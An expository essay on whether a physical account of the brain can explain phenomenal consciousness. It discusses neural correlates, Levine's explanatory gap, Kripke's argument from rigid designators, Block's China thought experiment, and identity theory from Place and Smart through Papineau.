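# Whether a physical account of consciousness can link brain and experience without presupposing consciousness

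## The question and the terms it needs

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Pain is the usual example. When a person touches a hot stove, nerves in the skin send signals to the spinal cord and brain, the brain processes them, and the person swears and keeps away from the stove afterwards. An observer with good enough instruments could record all of that. The burn also hurts, and philosophers call the way it feels to that person the phenomenal side of pain. "Consciousness" can also mean being awake or being able to report what one sees, but in the debate over whether brain science can explain consciousness, it nearly always refers to the felt side.

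In this section, B is the brain process and E is the pain. For decades, philosophers have used "the firing of C-fibres" to mean "whatever brain process goes with pain", although C-fibres are nerve fibres that run from the body's tissues to the spinal cord and are not in the brain. The inaccuracy matters little, because the arguments come out the same whichever brain process B is.

Neuroscientists first establish a correlation between B and E, meaning that the two kinds of event regularly occur together, whatever the reason. The philosophical question is whether a physical account of the brain can turn that correlation into an explanation of E, or must take E as given from the start. The question now matters to scientists too because, according to Mudrik et al. (2025), consciousness research is moving from the search for correlates towards theories of the mechanisms that underlie experience,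 and such theories offer explanations.

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of brain processes sufficient for a given experience. This standard definition comes from *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* by the philosopher Chalmers (2000). It specifies the smallest set because a whole living brain is also sufficient for a toothache, but includes parts irrelevant to it. It requires the processes only to be sufficient, which allows that a different process could go with the same experience, perhaps in an octopus or another person.

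Kozuch and Kriegel, in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, illustrate such a search with a vision experiment. Frank Tong and colleagues showed each subject a face through one eye and a house through the other. People in that position see the face and the house alternately, not a blend. A brain scanner detected more activity in a region specialised for faces when the subject saw the face, and more in a region that responds to places when the subject saw the house. The images stayed the same throughout, so the changes in activity matched changes in the experience. Kozuch and Kriegel still decline to conclude that the face region is the basis of seeing a face, since some other region might match the experience equally well and be the actual basis.

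### What can lie behind a correlation

If the search has succeeded and B is the neural correlate of E, four relations could explain why they occur together.

The least interesting explanation of a correlation is coincidence. A man wears the same scarf to five football matches, and his team wins all five. Over a longer run of matches, the correlation usually disappears. In *Binding the Mind*, the philosopher of science Lipton (1998) notes that coincidence becomes less likely as a correlation grows in extent and frequency. He assumes that many of the correlations between mind and brain are not coincidences, and few people in the debate would disagree.

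Causation is one event bringing about another, as when striking a match makes it light. The direction is not always obvious. Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, mentions that Tucson, Arizona, has the largest concentration of asthmatics in the United States, even though people think its very dry air is good for asthma. They moved there because they already had asthma. Sometimes neither event causes the other and both have a common cause, as when a drop in air pressure causes a barometer to fall and a storm to follow. As Lipton says, one can check this by pushing the needle down by hand, which does not change the weather.

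One thing constitutes another when it makes up the other, so that the other is nothing over and above it. A lump of clay, for example, constitutes a statue. The two occupy the same place at the same time, and the clay does not produce the statue as friction produces a flame. An account of the clay and its shape is also an account of the statue. Miller (2014) argues that consciousness researchers are looking for what constitutes an experience, but have no evident strategy for telling what constitutes an experience from what merely correlates with it.

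Identity holds when two names refer to one thing. Mark Twain was always where Samuel Clemens was because they were the same man. The standard scientific example is water and H2O, and another is temperature and the motion of molecules. Usage varies, since Kriegel, writing alone, classes water and H2O as constitution, while his article with Kozuch treats identity and constitution as rival explanations of a correlation. The difference between identity and constitution matters for pain, so it helps to have a way to tell them apart.

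Leibniz's law supplies one. It is the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that identical things are indiscernible: if "two" things are really one, they share all their properties. More formally:

If x = y, then for every property F, x has F if and only if y has F.

People mostly use the law to show that x and y are not identical, which takes only one property that x has and y lacks. If a lump of clay existed on Monday and was made into a statue on Tuesday, then on the usual view the clay is not identical with the statue, even though it makes up the whole of it, because the clay existed first. Lipton notes that, in the same way, two states in different places cannot be one state.

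The law does not apply to what somebody knows or believes about a thing under a particular name. A reader may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, but it would be a mistake to infer that they were two men. Similarly, a person can be certain of being in pain and never have heard of B, but this does not, by itself, show that pain and B are different things. Lipton lists features of conscious states that look more serious. Conscious states exist only from the point of view of the creature that has them, and that creature seems to have a kind of access to them that nobody else has. Much of the dispute is about whether these are real differences between E and B or more cases of one thing known in two ways.

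### Reductive and mechanistic explanation

A forecaster can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, but the barometer doesn't help explain the storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this example and adds that the ideal gas law does not explain why a gas expands when heated, because the law only describes in general terms what heated gases do. If B reliably goes with E, a scanner might one day let a doctor predict a patient's pain, but whether B explains E would remain an open question.

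Physicalists, who hold that everything, including experience, is physical or made up of the physical, generally hope for more. The most ambitious hope is for a reductive explanation, which shows how lower-level facts make a higher-level fact hold, leaving nothing unexplained. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, the philosopher Levine works through the example of water boiling at sea level.

To explain boiling, one first has to describe it in terms that a molecular theory can use. In these terms, boiling happens when, at a certain temperature, large bubbles of vapour form inside the liquid and burst at its surface. Levine regards this step as close to conceptual work, since it settles what the explanation has to account for. The rest is empirical. H2O molecules move at different speeds and attract one another. Some near the surface move fast enough to escape, which is evaporation. Escaping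 molecules exert a vapour pressure, which depends on how strongly the molecules attract one another and on their average kinetic energy. Heating the water raises this energy and so raises the vapour pressure. At 100°C the vapour pressure equals atmospheric pressure at sea level, so bubbles can form in the liquid without collapsing, and the water boils.

Someone who understands this explanation of boiling can also use it to work out, for instance, that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, where the air pressure is lower. Levine adds a stricter test. Given a rich enough version of the explanation, and with the rest of chemistry held fixed, nobody can coherently imagine H2O that fails to boil at 100°C at sea level. This gives "nothing left over" a fairly exact meaning, which is that once the lower-level facts are fixed, the higher-level fact could not be different.

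Biologists more often give mechanistic explanations, which account for what a system does by its parts, what those parts do and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives a similar definition. The heart, for example, has two upper and two lower chambers, with valves between the upper and lower ones and where the large arteries leave. A patch of cells in the wall of the right upper chamber sets off an electrical signal that makes the upper chambers contract and push blood into the lower ones. The signal pauses briefly, which gives the lower chambers time to fill before they contract too. The rising pressure shuts the valves behind the blood and opens the ones in front of it, so the blood can only leave through the arteries. Organisation matters as much as the parts do, because the same muscle contracting just as hard would not move blood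 round the body if the valves faced the wrong way.

The two kinds of explanation overlap, since the explanation of water includes plenty of mechanism, but they differ in what they require the explainer to show. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, stress that scientists who explain by mechanism use diagrams and simulations as well as sentences and logical inference. Levine accepts that explanations come in different forms, but insists that they must all show necessity. If the mechanism explains the capacity, it should be inconceivable that a creature has the mechanism but lacks the capacity. This demand seems harmless for the heart, because anyone who imagines the valves, muscle and signal all working normally, in a body with blood in it, has already imagined the heart pumping. For pain, much depends on whether one agrees with Levine that the demand is fair.

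### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking that a physical account has to start from experience, and so cannot explain it, runs as follows.

1. A physical account relates a brain process B to an experience E.
2. If B and E are distinct, the account establishes only that they go together, not why.
3. If B and E are one, people have to learn the identity from the same co-occurrence, and it still seems to leave something out.
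4. Either way, someone who has E must first pick it out.
5. So the account takes consciousness for granted and does not explain it.

Step 1 is meant to be neutral. "Relates" covers causing and constituting as well as being identical with.

Step 2, on the emptiness of accounts that keep B and E apart, covers constitution as well as causation, because by Leibniz's law the clay and the statue are distinct. Chemists can fill in what happens between the friction of the match and the flame, and anyone can see how clay of that shape amounts to a statue. According to step 2, nobody has anything comparable for B and E. Those who feel the puzzle, as Polger and Sufka describe it, ask why this sensation couldn't have gone with some other neural activity, or this activity with some other sensation. If that question has no answer, the link between B and E is a brute fact, one with no further explanation.

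Step 3 combines two ideas. The first is about evidence. Nobody discovers that pain is B by looking harder at the pain or at the brain, so any case for the identity has to start from the fact that pain and B occur together. The second is about what the identity explains once people accept it. Chemists also began with co-occurrence in the case of water, but they went on to use H2O to explain why water boils and freezes when it does, and that success is much of the reason for believing that water is H2O. Levine's argument that physical accounts leave a gap, first published in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), is the main source for the idea that pain is different. The word "seems" in the step is deliberate, because a thing can seem to be missing when it is not.

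Step 4 is about how anyone finds out about E. In the experiment with the face and the house, the images never changed, so the subjects were the ones who knew when they stopped seeing one and began seeing the other. Doctors likewise treat a sincere patient's report of pain as almost decisive, even when they can find no damaged tissue. The philosopher Bitbol (2008) argues in *Is Consciousness primary?* that researchers judge whether a subject is conscious by what the subject can report, but reporting takes memory and the ability to discriminate, so a subject might have an experience and fail to report it.

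The conclusion in step 5 contains two claims. The first, that the account does not explain E, depends on steps 2 and 3, which together cover every case because B and E are either two things or one. The second, that the account takes E for granted, depends on step 4. Somebody could accept one claim without accepting the other. The phrase "takes for granted" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to how researchers find E or to what their explanation of E assumes.

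The main positions diverge at different steps of the argument. Identity theorists, who hold that B and E are one process, reject step 3. They can grant that people learn the identity from co-occurrence, but they deny that it leaves anything out. Mechanists reject step 2 because they think an account of the brain's parts and their organisation can show why E comes with B. Naturalistic dualists, who hold that experience is distinct from the physical but tied to it by laws of nature, accept step 2 and build on it, taking those laws as basic. Phenomenologists, who start from experience as people live through it, build on step 4, and Bitbol goes on to something very like step 5. Illusionists reject step 4 as it stands because they think experience only seems to have the special felt quality that people take themselves to be picking out.

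## Levine's argument that physical accounts leave a gap

Joseph Levine built his 1983 paper on an argument against physicalism by Saul Kripke, who concluded that pain cannot be a brain process. Levine shares the intuition behind the argument but thinks Kripke went too far. He uses the intuition to argue that even if pain is a brain process, learning this would not explain why pain feels the way it does.

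### Kripke on heat and pain

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, relies on the idea of a rigid designator, which is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid. "The inventor of bifocals" is not, because Franklin could have lived without inventing them, and the phrase would then have referred to someone else or to nobody. So "Franklin was the inventor of bifocals" is true but might have been false. This can't happen when both expressions are rigid:

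If a and b are rigid designators and a = b, then a = b in every possible situation in which a exists.

Kripke takes "heat", "the motion of molecules", "pain" and "the firing of C-fibres" all to be rigid. So if pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could exist without the other. Yet it is easy to imagine C-fibres firing in someone who feels no pain, or heat turning out to be something other than the motion of molecules. If the identities are true, anyone who imagines these things is making a mistake, and Kripke asks what the mistake is.

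He has an answer for heat. People pick out heat by a sensation it causes in them, which he calls S. Causing S is not essential to heat, since a fire would heat the air even if no creature were there to feel it. Someone who claims to imagine heat without molecular motion is really imagining something else causing S, and someone who claims to imagine molecular motion without heat is really imagining creatures in whom the motion does not cause S. Both situations are possible, but heat is still molecular motion in each.

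This diagnosis fails for pain. Suppose somebody imagines C-fibres firing without pain. To treat the case like heat, an identity theorist would have to reply that this person is really imagining C-fibres firing without anyone feeling the firing as pain. But if nobody feels it as pain, there is no pain. People detect heat through a sensation, and the heat and the sensation can each occur without the other. People feel pain directly, without an intermediate sensation, and whatever feels exactly like pain is pain.

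Kripke also makes the point by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures that feel the motion as heat is a separate task. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to make creatures with C-fibres and stimulate them. It seems that God would then have to do something more to make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, rather than as a tickle or as nothing at all. If so, the stimulation could exist without the pain, and the two are not identical. Kripke doesn't claim to have proved this. He allows that identity theorists may have replies he has not discussed, and says only that his considerations count heavily against the usual forms of materialism, the older name for physicalism.

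### Why the identity of pain explains less

Levine thinks a physicalist can resist Kripke's argument by saying that C-fibres firing without pain only seems possible. Kripke himself holds that a thing can seem possible and not be, and Levine accepts that nothing in Kripke's argument rules out this reply. But the reply doesn't explain why the appearance of possibility stays for pain when, for heat, it goes away once somebody points out the mistake.

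Levine argues that the identity of heat with molecular motion leaves nothing out. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever causes sensations of warmth, makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and makes some gases rise. In his view, our notion of heat consists entirely of this causal role, so once physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could play that role, there is nothing more we need to understand about what heat is.

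Pain has a causal role too. It warns of damage and makes people avoid whatever caused it. If a pin excites nerve endings, the nerve endings excite C-fibres, and the C-fibres make the hand pull away, then the C-fibres explain how pain plays this role. Levine considers this an important part of what needs explaining. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels. C-fibre firing seems to fit that feeling no better than it would fit some other, so identifying pain with C-fibre firing makes the feeling "merely a brute fact".

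Levine gives a second example from vision. Let R be the full physical account of what happens when someone sees a ripe McIntosh apple, including the wavelengths, receptors and processing, and let G be the account for a cucumber. R and G differ, and so do the experiences. Yet it seems as easy to imagine G underlying the experience of red as R. Levine thinks this would be harder to imagine if R explained why the apple looks the way it does.

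One could object that identifying heat with molecular motion also leaves a gap, because molecular motion doesn't explain why heat feels warm. Levine agrees that it doesn't, but replies that the feeling of warmth is an experience, and so is part of the problem he is describing.

Lipton turns this point into a dilemma. Scientists could identify heat with molecular motion because they first separated heat from the sensation of heat. They never claimed that the sensation is molecular motion in the hot object, and Lipton remarks that, for all he knows, the molecules in his brain speed up when he touches something very cold. Researchers can't set the feeling aside in this way when the feeling is what they want to identify, but if they leave it in, Lipton says, nobody can see how the identity could hold.

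The philosopher John Searle agrees that heat is a bad model and proposes solidity as a better one. A solid is a lattice of vibrating molecules, and solidity depends on that structure in a way that heat may not. Lipton answers that here too, people understand the identity only after setting aside how it feels to press on something hard. Invisible light is also a poor model. It causes no visual sensation, so physicists had nothing to set aside when they identified it with photons of certain energies.

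Lipton's dilemma weakens the hope that science will identify pain with a brain process as it identified heat and light with physical processes, because those successes depended on leaving sensations aside. The dilemma does not show that the attempt must fail, and Lipton doesn't think it does. He concludes that scientists should look for the causes of experiences and leave the identity question to philosophers. He points out that causes need not resemble their effects or make them inevitable.

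He also thinks that a causal account might explain why someone has one experience rather than another, even if it cannot explain why the person is conscious at all. This is compatible with what Levine says about apples and cucumbers, because the two are answering different questions. The difference between R and G can explain why a person's experience changes when they turn from a cucumber to an apple. Levine wants to know why R goes with the experience of seeing the apple.

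### Functionalism and the nation of China

Levine expects many physicalists to reply that they never identified pain with C-fibres. They are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it consists of. On this view, pain without C-fibres is easy to imagine because some other material could play the role.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state 1, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel gets nothing and puts the machine into state 2. In state 2, a nickel gets a Coke and a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. These rules are all there is to being in state 2, and either cogs or circuits could implement them. Functionalists think pain is like this, with a much longer table of rules.

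Block then imagines that the government of China agrees to run such a table for an hour. It gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one simple task. For example, if the current state is G and a particular input arrives, a citizen sends a particular output signal and changes the state to M. Satellites display the current state to everyone. The radios connect the citizens to an artificial body, whose sense organs supply the inputs and whose movements the outputs control. For that hour, the system has the functional organisation of a human being. Functionalism implies that it is in pain whenever it is in the state that functionalists identify with pain, but Block doubts that it feels anything.

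He grants that intuitions of this kind are fallible, since a lump of quivering grey matter doesn't seem a likely home for experience either. He treats the cases differently because people know that they have both brains and experiences, which overrides any doubt about brains. Nobody has similar knowledge about the Chinese system. The system might wince, but the best explanation is that its designers wanted it to mimic a human being.

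Paul and Patricia Churchland object that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, a number beyond anyone's comprehension, as Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. This is a reasonable worry about Block's example, since few people would trust their intuitions about a crowd of that size. It is less of a problem for Levine, who needs only the appearance that something could be in F without being in pain. He can also drop the example and ask why a state that plays the role of pain in an ordinary human being should feel the way pain does.

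The inverted spectrum raises a similar difficulty. It seems that two people could share a functional description while apples give one the experience that cucumbers give the other. John Locke had already imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, although both men would call the violet blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, tests could detect a complete inversion of this kind in someone whose vision was otherwise normal. Yellows, for example, are most vivid when they are light, and blues when they are darker, so the inverted person would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows". This matters for the claim that a hidden inversion is possible in humans, but Levine claims only that one can imagine R and G with their experiences exchanged.

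Some functionalists responded to such cases by proposing that functional organisation determines whether a creature is conscious at all, and its physical make-up determines what each experience is like. Levine points out that this returns them to identifying the feel of an experience with something physical, so Kripke's argument applies again.

### Why a brute fact is acceptable in gravity

Every explanation stops somewhere, and a physicalist might say that this one stops at the link between brain states and feelings. Levine considers a case in which stopping seems fine. Newton's law gives the gravitational force F between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

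F = G m₁m₂ / r²

As Levine understands it, the value of the gravitational constant is a brute fact that physicists do not derive from any more basic law. Yet the laws of gravity explain why things fall, and he doesn't feel that they leave anything out. Why, then, should the link between C-fibres and pain need explaining?

Levine admits that he can't fully answer this without a theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, which he doesn't have. He does say that one well-known model of explanation is inadequate, the model on which we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, and Jones's C-fibres are firing, then it follows that Jones is in pain. The deduction is valid, but someone who was puzzled before would still be puzzled.

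Levine has a reason for expecting more of an explanation in the case of pain. Only highly organised physical systems have minds. One can expect some facts at the bottom level of physics to be arbitrary, but it would be odd for a new brute fact to appear only when billions of cells are arranged as a brain. Physicalism, as he understands it, implies that any phenomenon not described in the terms of fundamental physics has a mechanism that can be described in those terms, and that this mechanism makes the phenomenon intelligible. If that is right, there are no brute facts like the value of G in psychology.

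This reasoning challenges only physicalists. Naturalistic dualists can say that experience does not result from organisation the way boiling or pumping does, and that the laws connecting it to brains are as basic as the law of gravity. A physicalist could reject Levine's reading of physicalism and accept some brute facts about complex systems, but would still have to explain why such facts occur only where experience is involved.

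### Pain in a hydraulic alien

Levine also argues, as a corollary, that even if pain is identical with some physical state, nobody could determine which one.

Levine's example, taken from the philosopher David Lewis, is an alien with a hydraulic nervous system and no C-fibres. When something injures the alien, valves that Levine calls D-valves open in its body, and it does everything a person in pain would do. There are now two hypotheses about what pain is. On the narrow hypothesis, pain is the firing of C-fibres. On the wide hypothesis, pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves.

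| Case | Narrow hypothesis | Wide hypothesis | What observers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, C-fibres firing | pain | pain | reports pain, pulls away |
| Human, C-fibres not firing | no pain | no pain | no report, no reaction |
| Alien, D-valves open | no pain | pain | reports pain, pulls away |

Humans have no D-valves, so the two hypotheses make the same predictions about every human being. If E is all the evidence that researchers could ever collect from humans, then E is equally probable on both. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of their probabilities stays where it was before anyone collected E:

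P(narrow | E) / P(wide | E) = P(narrow) / P(wide)

A perfect correlation across billions of people would therefore not favour the narrow hypothesis over the wide one. The hypotheses differ on whether the alien feels pain, but studying the alien doesn't help, because its valves would make it report pain whether or not it felt any.

Functionalists argue that pain cannot be C-fibre firing because aliens without C-fibres could feel pain. Levine instead claims that nobody can tell whether such an alien is in pain. He thinks functionalists cannot tell either, since they would have to decide how similar an alien's functional organisation must be to a human's before its state feels the same.

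The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a principle that would exclude the wide hypothesis. Roughly, if the firing of C-fibres alone explains the effects of pain in humans, then an "either C-fibres or D-valves" state is not a legitimate candidate for what pain is. Levine replies that the principle begs the question because it assumes that whatever explains the causal role of pain also determines how pain feels, which is the claim he disputes.

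Someone who understands why a heart pumps blood can tell that a mechanical heart pumps it too, and knows which differences in material are irrelevant. If people understood in the same way why firing C-fibres hurt, they could look for the relevant features in the D-valves and settle whether D-valves produce pain too. The corollary therefore depends on the gap.

The gap may not depend on the corollary, though. Polcyn (2005), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, agrees with Levine that the identity of pain with a brain state is not fully intelligible, but thinks we can still have all the evidence we need to believe it. If C-fibre firing has the effects that people attribute to pain, that is a good reason to identify the two. Polcyn quotes Levine saying in 1993 that people would accept such an identity on these grounds. This seems reasonable for human pain, but it doesn't help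 with the alien. The D-valves explain the alien's behaviour as well as C-fibres explain ours, so it remains open whether the alien feels pain.

### What Levine does not conclude

Levine says his argument does not show that physicalism is false. Pain may be the firing of C-fibres, and our failure to understand how may be due to the limits of human understanding rather than the nature of pain. He thinks this makes his argument a weaker attack on physicalism than Kripke's, but that it better captures why physicalism makes many philosophers uneasy.

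Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz drew a different conclusion from a similar thought much earlier. In a passage of 1714 that *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* quotes, he imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz inferred that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine. This inference is too quick, because a visitor inside a chess computer would see nothing that looked like chess, but an engineer could still explain the moves by what the parts do. Levine's version avoids this objection because it depends on whether anyone could explain the feeling from a complete account of the parts, not on what a visitor would see.

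Levine names Locke as a forerunner. In *Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*, written in the late seventeenth century, Locke found it conceivable that the motion of one body should change the motion of another, but saw "no conceivable connexion" between the size, shape or motion of particles and a yellow colour or a sweet taste. He could only suppose that God had chosen to attach the sensations to the motions. Still, he thought it impossible to know whether God had given some matter the power to think, and he criticised people who reject one view of the soul as inconceivable and then adopt the opposite view, which is just as hard to conceive.

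Levine thinks a physicalist can escape his argument only by denying or dissolving the intuition that something is left to explain. He expects this to require more scepticism about felt qualities than many physicalists would like. Many of his critics have tried the less drastic reply that an identity, once established, needs no explanation.

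## Identity theory: the two phenomena are one

Identity theorists reply that an identity needs no explanation. They hold that an experience such as pain is a brain process and nothing more. They identify pain in general, not just a particular instance such as Jones's pain last Tuesday, with a kind of brain process. They accept the first half of step 3 but deny that the identity leaves anything out.

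### Place and Smart

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place defends the claim that consciousness is a process in the brain as a reasonable scientific hypothesis. Many philosophers in the 1950s thought that logic alone could refute this claim, because "pain" does not mean "brain process" and one can say without contradiction that a man is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. Place replies that "is" has more than one use. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but somebody has to look to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true. "Table" and "packing case" have unrelated meanings, yet both can adequately describe the same object. Place thinks "consciousness is a process in the brain" is a statement of this second kind.

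It is less obvious how anyone could check the claim that consciousness is a brain process. A walker can discover that a cloud is a mass of droplets by going into one, but however closely people attend to a pain, they won't observe nerve impulses. Place therefore compares consciousness to lightning. Staring at a flash doesn't reveal electric charges either, yet physicists say that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Place suggests they say this because the theory of electric charges directly explains what ordinary observers report, since charges moving through the air produce the visual stimulation that makes people say they saw a flash. He doesn't think it is enough that the two always occur together. Tides vary with the phases of the moon, but nobody takes a record of tide levels to be a record of the moon's phases. To show that consciousness is a brain process, then, scientists would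 have to explain subjects' reports of their experiences by what happens in their brains.

Place thought this was less difficult than physiologists supposed, because he thought they were committing what he calls the phenomenological fallacy. Someone who has stared at a bright light may afterwards see a green patch, called an after-image, when there is nothing green in front of them or in their brain. Place says there is no green thing. The person is reporting the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light, and a physiologist can explain the report by showing that the same sort of brain process is going on. The fallacy is to assume that there is a green thing, and so to conclude that it exists in some inner, non-physical place. Place's argument removes one bad reason for believing in non-physical objects, but it wouldn't satisfy Levine, who would ask why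 that brain process goes with that experience in either case.

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) makes the claim stricter by saying that sensations are identical with brain processes in the sense that 7 is identical with the smallest prime number greater than 5. Place's example may not be an identity in this sense, because a packing case can exist before anyone uses it as a table, just as the clay can exist before the statue. Smart rejects a mere correlation because saying that sensations go with brain processes treats them as something extra, and "You cannot correlate something with itself." In his example, a detective can connect footprints with Bill Sikes the burglar, but not Bill Sikes with Bill Sikes.

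Smart's main reason for believing the theory is Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more things than one needs. Scientists were increasingly able to explain living things as physical and chemical mechanisms, and only sensations seemed to be left out. If sensations were not physical, they would be "nomological danglers", Herbert Feigl's phrase for things connected to the rest of nature by special laws of their own. Smart expects physicists to discover new basic laws, but only about simple things such as particles. A basic law linking a sensation to an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike anything known to science. Levine also thinks that brute facts should not first appear in brains, but he uses this to press physicalists for an explanation, not to argue against dualism as Smart does.

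Smart admits that no conceivable experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences, which cause nothing. He compares the choice to one in nineteenth-century geology, when the naturalist Philip Gosse maintained that God created the earth in about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could count against this, but it leaves millions of facts about the rocks unexplained, and no scientist would take it seriously. Smart thinks simplicity counts against dualism in the same way, provided that no good philosophical argument forces us to be dualists. Kripke's and Levine's later arguments make that condition much harder to grant.

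Smart thought that sensations are brain processes but might not have been. Kripke's argument about rigid designators persuaded most later identity theorists that if pain is a certain brain process, it could not have been anything else. They now say that the identity is necessary but that we can discover it only through evidence, as with water and H2O.

### Evidence or definition

There is an older way of arriving at the identity, which David Lewis and David Armstrong defended. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, set it out as a short deduction:

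1. Pain is whatever state plays role R, where R covers the typical causes and effects of pain, such as burns and pulling away.
2. Neuroscientists find that B plays role R.
3. So pain is B.

The first premise comes from the meaning of the word "pain", and only the second needs experimental evidence. If both are true, the deduction both justifies and explains the identity.

Most identity theorists since the 1990s reject the first premise. They agree with Levine that when people think of pain in the ordinary way, they think of how it feels, and that no role follows from this. They therefore can't deduce the identity from the physical facts and the meaning of the word "pain". They have to support it with evidence instead, and they have two main arguments.

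### Identity as the best explanation of correlations

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin are the best-known defenders of the first argument. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, adapts a version by Jared Bates, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For every kind of experience E there is a kind of physical state B such that a being has E if and only if it has B, and this would hold in other circumstances too.
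2. One possible explanation is that each E is identical with its B.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. So each E is identical with its B.

Dualists can accept premise 1, and usually do. But it is stronger than anything a search for neural correlates could establish, because it requires B to be both necessary and sufficient for the experience in any being. If an octopus felt pain through a different process, the premise would be false, unless B were broad enough to cover both processes. Levine's hydraulic alien shows how hard it would be to find out whether a being that worked differently from us felt pain.

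Premise 3 depends on how strong the rival explanations are. Besides coincidence, the obvious ones are causation, a common cause and basic psychophysical laws, which Hohwy (2011) considers in *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*. If B caused E, we would expect B to come first, but the two occur at the same time. If something else caused both, it should be possible to change one without the other, as with Lipton's barometer, and Hohwy thinks the evidence is against this. Basic laws are possible, but they would be Smart's danglers. Hill and McLaughlin also emphasise that identity theory is simpler. The dualist needs two kinds of properties and many extra basic laws, roughly one for each kind of experience, while the identity theorist needs only physical properties and no extra laws.

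Bates shows that the correlation does follow from the identity. Suppose that E is B, and take any person, Ann. By Leibniz's law, if Ann has E then she has B, and if she has B then she has E. Ann could have been anyone, so everyone has E if and only if they have B.

### Conscious causes and physical effects

The second argument starts from what experiences do. A burn hurts, and the pain makes someone hold their hand under a cold tap. Papineau calls this the causal argument, and Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig give its premises:

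1. Conscious states have physical effects, such as behaviour.
2. Every physical effect has a physical cause that is sufficient for it.
3. The physical effects of conscious states do not have two separate causes, each sufficient alone.
4. So conscious states are physical states.

Premise 2 is causal closure. A physiologist tracing an arm's movement towards the tap would follow it back to muscles, then motor nerves, then other activity in the brain, and would expect to find a physical cause at every step. Premise 3 rules out overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him. This happens occasionally, but it would be very strange if it happened every time anyone acted because of a pain. If the pain really moves the arm, and physical causes are enough to move it, then the pain must be one of those physical causes.

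Scientists did not always accept closure. Papineau points out in *The Problem of Consciousness* that they long allowed for many forces besides impact and gravity, including vital forces and conscious mental forces. Only in the mid-twentieth century did a detailed understanding of the chemistry and electricity of neurons convince most of them that there was no room for special mental forces. He notes that the familiar modern arguments for physicalism date from the same period. Because closure rests on evidence rather than logic, a dualist may reject it, but must then predict that somewhere in the brain physical causes are not enough, and nobody has found such a place.

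Epiphenomenalists accept causal closure and reject premise 1, so on their view pain never causes anyone to run a burn under the tap. Few people can believe this when they have burnt themselves, but their disbelief doesn't refute it.

Premise 3 has a different weakness, which is that an effect can have two sufficient causes if they are closely enough related. Andrew Melnyk, a physicalist, reviewed a book by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim that relies on a similar principle. In *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, Melnyk gives the example of a man who gets tipsy from five whiskeys. Drinking the whiskeys was sufficient to make him tipsy, and so was drinking the alcohol in them. The two are not identical, since whiskey is not pure alcohol, but they are not separate causes in the way two bullets are. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that pain is either identical with something physical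 or intimately related to it, perhaps as a statue is to its clay. This is enough for physicalism but not for strict identity.

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, allows that if different creatures have pain by means of different physical states, pain may be identical with some more general property, such as being in a state that plays a certain causal role. He isn't committed to any particular material kind. He also says that causal closure gives us reason to think that every kind of experience is some material kind, even where researchers have no direct evidence about which one. The argument from correlations can't support this conclusion in those cases, because it needs the correlations first.

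### Why an identity might need no explanation

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, Levine would still ask why B feels like this and not like something else. Papineau answers, "Identities need no explanation." Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens might reasonably ask why he had two names, or why nobody had told them before, but it would make no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. The identity could not have been otherwise, so nothing had to make it true.

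Many philosophers think pain differs from water because we can deduce that water is H2O from the physical facts and the meaning of "water", but cannot make a similar deduction for pain. Papineau doubts that the deduction works even for water. He also points out that nobody can deduce from physics that today is Tuesday, and that nobody finds this mysterious. But his main challenge is to ask what the deduction would explain that an identity based on evidence leaves unexplained, and he considers four candidates.

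Having dealt with the identity itself, Papineau turns to our reason for believing it. Frank Jackson has argued that materialists have no basis for such beliefs without a deduction. Papineau replies that people can observe that two kinds occur together, or that they behave alike. Water expands on freezing and so does H2O, which is good evidence that they are the same. People learned how water behaves by watching it freeze, not by thinking about their concept of water. Similarly, if injury causes both pain and the firing of C-fibres, and both lead to avoidance, that is evidence that they are the same, whether or not this is part of what "pain" means.

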